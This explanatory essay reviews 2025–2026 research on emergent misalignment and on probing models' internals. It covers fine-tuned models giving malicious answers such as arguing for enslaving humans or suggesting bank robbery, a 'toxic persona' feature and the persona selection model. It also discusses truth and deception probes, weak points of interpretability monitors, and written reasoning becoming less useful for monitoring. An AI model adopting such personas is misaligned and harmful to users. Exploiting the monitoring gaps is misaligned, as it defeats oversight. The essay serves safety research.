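The argument assumes that a little training can activate a broad concept learned in pretraining. The best evidence for this comes from training that made models behave worse. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including arguments for enslaving humans. They called this emergent misalignment.

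In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect after training models on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and maths. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Correct advice had no such effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed about as much as the ordinary one, so the cause can't simply be that fine-tuning weakens trained refusals. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also led to broad misalignment. A reward, as a single number, carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

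To find it, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activity over some of its pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million components. They picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad answers. They then steered the models by adding a component's direction to a model's internal activity or subtracting it. The component with the strongest effect responds most to text in which morally questionable characters speak, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential components respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

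This suggests how training a model on bad car advice could lead it to recommend bank robbery. To predict text, a model has to learn how many different kinds of characters speak, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful mechanic to give bad advice about brakes, so fine-tuning on that advice makes the model more likely to imitate a villain in other ways too. When models were trained with reinforcement learning, some produced written reasoning that mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

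The toxic persona also became more active before misaligned answers appeared in the behavioural tests. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad answers reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

### Villains on the web

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models and tried to find out where such components come from. Steering with one component made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Steering with components chosen at random from those that had changed most had almost no effect. Steering could also reduce misalignment, as strengthening a component linked to the assistant's role cut misaligned answers in a fine-tuned Llama model from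 22.9% to 1.7%.

The rise in a component's activity during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly that component affected behaviour. A researcher who looked only at the largest changes could therefore pick the wrong explanation. Similarly, a model may not rely on the dominant feature in its representation.

Vetter and colleagues then ran a million web documents through the models to see which most activated the influential components. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a wide range of sarcastic writing. This evidence is only correlational, and the documents came from a public collection that may differ from the models' training text, which is secret. Testing the link directly, by adding or removing such documents and repeating the pretraining, was too expensive.

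Fine-tuning three of the models on the documents did not reliably produce coherent misaligned answers. In Gemma 3 27B, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and by that point 32% were incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI model had written from the same documents raised the misaligned share to 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. When the questions and answers came from random documents, the misaligned share was 4.0%. The subject matter therefore contributed to the effect, but so did the question-and-answer format or the AI-written style. Pretraining may have already taught the models about the villain, and the fine-tuning may have connected the villain to the assistant's role.

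### The persona selection model

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) turn this idea into a general account of AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the example's answer to its request, because in their account training makes the Assistant more like that character.

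The account explains why training on the same insecure code does not cause broad misalignment when the user's prompt explicitly asks for it. Someone who writes insecure code on request is being helpful, while someone who slips it in unasked is probably careless or malicious. If the code alone caused the misalignment, the wording of the request should make little difference. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century.

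Marks and colleagues also cite evidence that descriptions of AI in a model's pretraining text affect how it later behaves as an assistant. Adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI made the assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

Those who argue that later training reuses components from pretraining acknowledge that the internal evidence may be biased in their favour. Researchers can most easily interpret components that resemble familiar human concepts, and those may be the ones that later training reuses. They could more easily miss anything that later training builds from scratch.

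Their main open question is how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the model is like a neutral simulator, and only the characters it simulates have goals. At the other, the model has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. In between, later training might give the model a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to keep users engaged, even if no single character has that aim.

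In an experiment that shows why this is hard to settle, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless maths problem and a request to help poison a city's water. The model completed the message with the result that led to the maths problem 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across variants of the test, the pretrained model, before later training, usually gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues don't think that this and their other observations strongly favour any of these views. They add that the account could become less accurate as developers do more training after pretraining, although they saw no sign of this during 2025.

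### Why a narrow lesson spreads

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on models' internals, which found that harmful fine-tuning leads more easily to general misalignment than to misbehaviour confined to the subject of the training. In principle, a model could still learn to write insecure code and remain helpful in every other way.

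Simplicity bias would explain this. Suppose it takes 50 bits to select a malicious character and 30 more to specify "but only when writing code". If every training example involves code, the extra 30 bits never improve the fit, however many examples there are. Examples of good behaviour on other subjects would justify the extra bits, because only the narrow rule fits them, and researchers have proposed mixing them in as a defence. Marks and colleagues argue similarly that networks tend to reuse what they have already learned, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals.

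In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one combination of model and subject, looking for a way to teach the model the narrow task with less damage elsewhere. None gave better general behaviour while fitting the training data equally well. A strong preference for the broad solution would produce this result, although different training data might still work.

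Retraining can suppress a model's broad persona while leaving some of a narrow habit in place. When Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned model on either correct code or correct health advice, its misaligned answers almost disappeared. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, its original habit, than the one retrained on correct code.

So the two explanations are compatible: a model can rely on a concept people would recognise, such as a villain, while simplicity bias makes it apply that concept more widely than the training data required. But the concept doesn't spread equally in all directions. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful answers for one subject (medicine, finance or sports) and one type of task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising), then tested them on all the combinations. Misalignment spread easily to new subjects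 but less easily to new types of task. This is partly because some tasks, such as summarising a maths passage, leave little room for a harmful answer that still makes sense. But that doesn't explain why the effect was usually strongest on the type of task used in training. A model that had only learned to act like a villain should misbehave wherever it can, so these models probably also learned something specific to the task.

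Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that they could use a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This worked even with activity from the pretrained model, before any instruction training. What a model learned in pretraining therefore affects which questions get misaligned answers, as well as whether the misalignment spreads.

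### When the model has seen it before

Askin and colleagues tested the influence of pretraining more directly in an artificial world where they controlled all the data. Each prompt was a sequence of steps, and each task had two valid answers, A and B. For example, one might be the last step and the other the first step. They pretrained a small model on these tasks, trained it to give A answers everywhere, and then fine-tuned it to give B answers for one task in one subject. "Misalignment" here means only giving B answers.

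They then varied how common the second kind of answer had been in pretraining, from 32.5% to 100%. This made little difference on the easiest task, where the second kind of answer spread to other subjects 15% to 18% of the time. On the hardest task, the spread rose from about 7% to 15%. It also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate in the subject used for fine-tuning, so the increase was not only because the model had learned the fine-tuning task better. More exposure to a behaviour in pretraining can therefore make it spread more widely, at least on a task the model has not learned well.

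This world contains no villains, and neither kind of answer is better. Yet the effect of fine-tuning spread to subjects it had not covered, perhaps because the model used the same computation for a task in every subject. The breadth of emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on a human-like concept. Two more specific findings are stronger evidence: the toxic persona feature responds to villains' speech, and the broad effect does not appear when the fine-tuning prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.

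### Other explanations

Costa and Vicente suspect that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), they asked models to play 100 characters and answer a morality questionnaire ten times as each. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the ends of the six-point scale in 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. Across four model families, a measure of how consistently models answered as the same character fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. Much of this loss therefore came from fine-tuning in general.

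The models' general knowledge did not measurably decline, and GPT-4o still followed simple instructions perfectly. After one large model was trained on insecure code, its internal activity for 1,000 characters varied along fewer directions. If fine-tuning only replaced a helpful Assistant with a villain, the other characters should have stayed intact. However, a villain might also play the other roles carelessly, and the questionnaire can't rule this out. Fine-tuning may also both replace the Assistant and damage the other characters.

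Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is as robust as it seems. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper also reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. These results are a reason for caution about quick cures such as Wang and colleagues', which needed only 120 examples of correct code. However, Askin and colleagues also found that good examples from almost any subject and task restored good behaviour.

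The measurements are uncertain too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that scores for the same answers can change substantially with a different AI judge or threshold. It also describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested. The steering results are harder to dismiss, because the same component could make behaviour worse or better. But most of these studies also used AI judges, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the effects.

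The villain example is encouraging for alignment by default in one respect, because a little training activated a broad concept that people recognise. But villains are stock figures in fiction, and steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona made it answer like a comically evil character. Human values are a less obvious target. Marks and colleagues describe research in which the Assistant lay close to helpful, professional human characters, along an axis that already existed in the pretrained models. A helpful professional is a useful character for a model to play, but may still tell clients what they want to hear. Training on answers that raters like would not necessarily remove that habit.

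### Searching for truth without labels

Reading a concept such as truth from a model's internal activity might make further training unnecessary. The simplest way is to train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. But people sometimes label statements wrongly, and for the hardest questions nobody may know the right label. Researchers have therefore tried to find truth without labels, using the fact that a statement and its opposite can't both be true.

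In one such method, a probe gives each statement a probability $p$ of being true. For a statement $x^+$ and its opposite $x^-$, the training loss is

$$\big(p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The left-hand term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The right-hand term prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The loss is zero when the probe is certain that exactly one statement in each pair is true.

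Many features other than truth can meet this condition. Suppose a model represents each statement with two numbers, one for popular belief and one for truth.

| Statement | Popular belief | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth orbits the Sun | 5 | 1 |
| The Sun orbits the Earth | −5 | −1 |
| Bats are blind | 5 | −1 |
| Bats can see | −5 | 1 |

A probe that uses only popular belief and one that uses only truth are both perfectly consistent, so the loss doesn't favour either, but the training procedure may. To be 99.3% confident, a probe needs a weight of 1 on popular belief or 5 on truth. If training favours small weights, it will produce the probe that uses popular belief, which will classify "bats are blind" as true. A method that finds the direction in which opposite statements differ most will also pick out popular belief, because popular belief accounts for 96% of the squared difference.

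Farquhar and colleagues raised this kind of objection in 2023, arguing that an unsupervised search can return whichever feature is most prominent, with nothing to identify that feature as truth. Even a probe that finds truth may label true statements false and false ones true, because swapping the two labels throughout leaves the loss unchanged. The problem resembles feature suppression, except that here the model has learned both features and the probe finds only one.

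A few labels could help, but only if they cover cases where popular belief is wrong, such as the statements about bats, and the labeller knows the correct answers.

### Truth on new statements

There is reason to expect a language model to represent truth, because detecting it can improve the model's predictions. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a very small model that reads one factual claim and then predicts another. If the first claim is true, the model can predict a correct second claim with more confidence. A linear probe can separate true statements from false ones in this model, but only if the model includes a normalisation step, which rescales its internal activity. This separation appears even when all the training examples are true.

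*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found a consistent direction representing truth in only some language models, and whether a model had one was closely related to how capable it was. Where the direction was distinct, simple probes trained on labelled statements could find it. These probes were accurate enough to improve question answering by filtering out unreliable answers.

A probe can score almost perfectly on familiar statements and still fail on slightly different ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on versions containing "not". On a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means labeling true statements false and false ones true, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored nearly 1 on the original statements and about 0 on the negated ones.

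These probes may have detected whether the words in a statement belonged together. "Paris" and "France" go together in both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France", so a probe that responds to the association would label both statements true. In the middle layers, probes trained on the simple statements also worked on the negated ones, perhaps because the model had by then combined "not" with the rest of the sentence.

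Researchers could not tell from the scores on familiar statements that the early probes were using something other than truth. Deception probes present the same problem, since they may have learned the tone or subject of the deceptive examples. Even a probe that works on new statements may not identify what causes the model's answers, as Tiwari and colleagues found when they deleted the components most similar to their truth probe.

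### From complete explanations to monitors

Interpretability teams have recently lowered their ambitions. For years, Anthropic's team hoped to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable components and working out how these interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular problems and measuring progress on them.

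One reason for the change is that many safety checks involve reading a model's written reasoning, which developers may no longer be able to rely on. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators also need to know what led a model to misbehave in real incidents, including attempts to hide forbidden actions.

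Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating some of its internal activity into words is easier. One tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. To build it, researchers measure how small changes in a layer's activity affect what comes later, and average the results over many positions in a text. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described preliminary work on an improved version. Noise from some positions had spoiled the average, so the new version groups similar activity and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it more reliably found the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning.

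Anthropic already builds monitors for deployed models on tools that turn the models' internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Like a probe, such a tool may detect a prominent concept that had little effect on what the model did.
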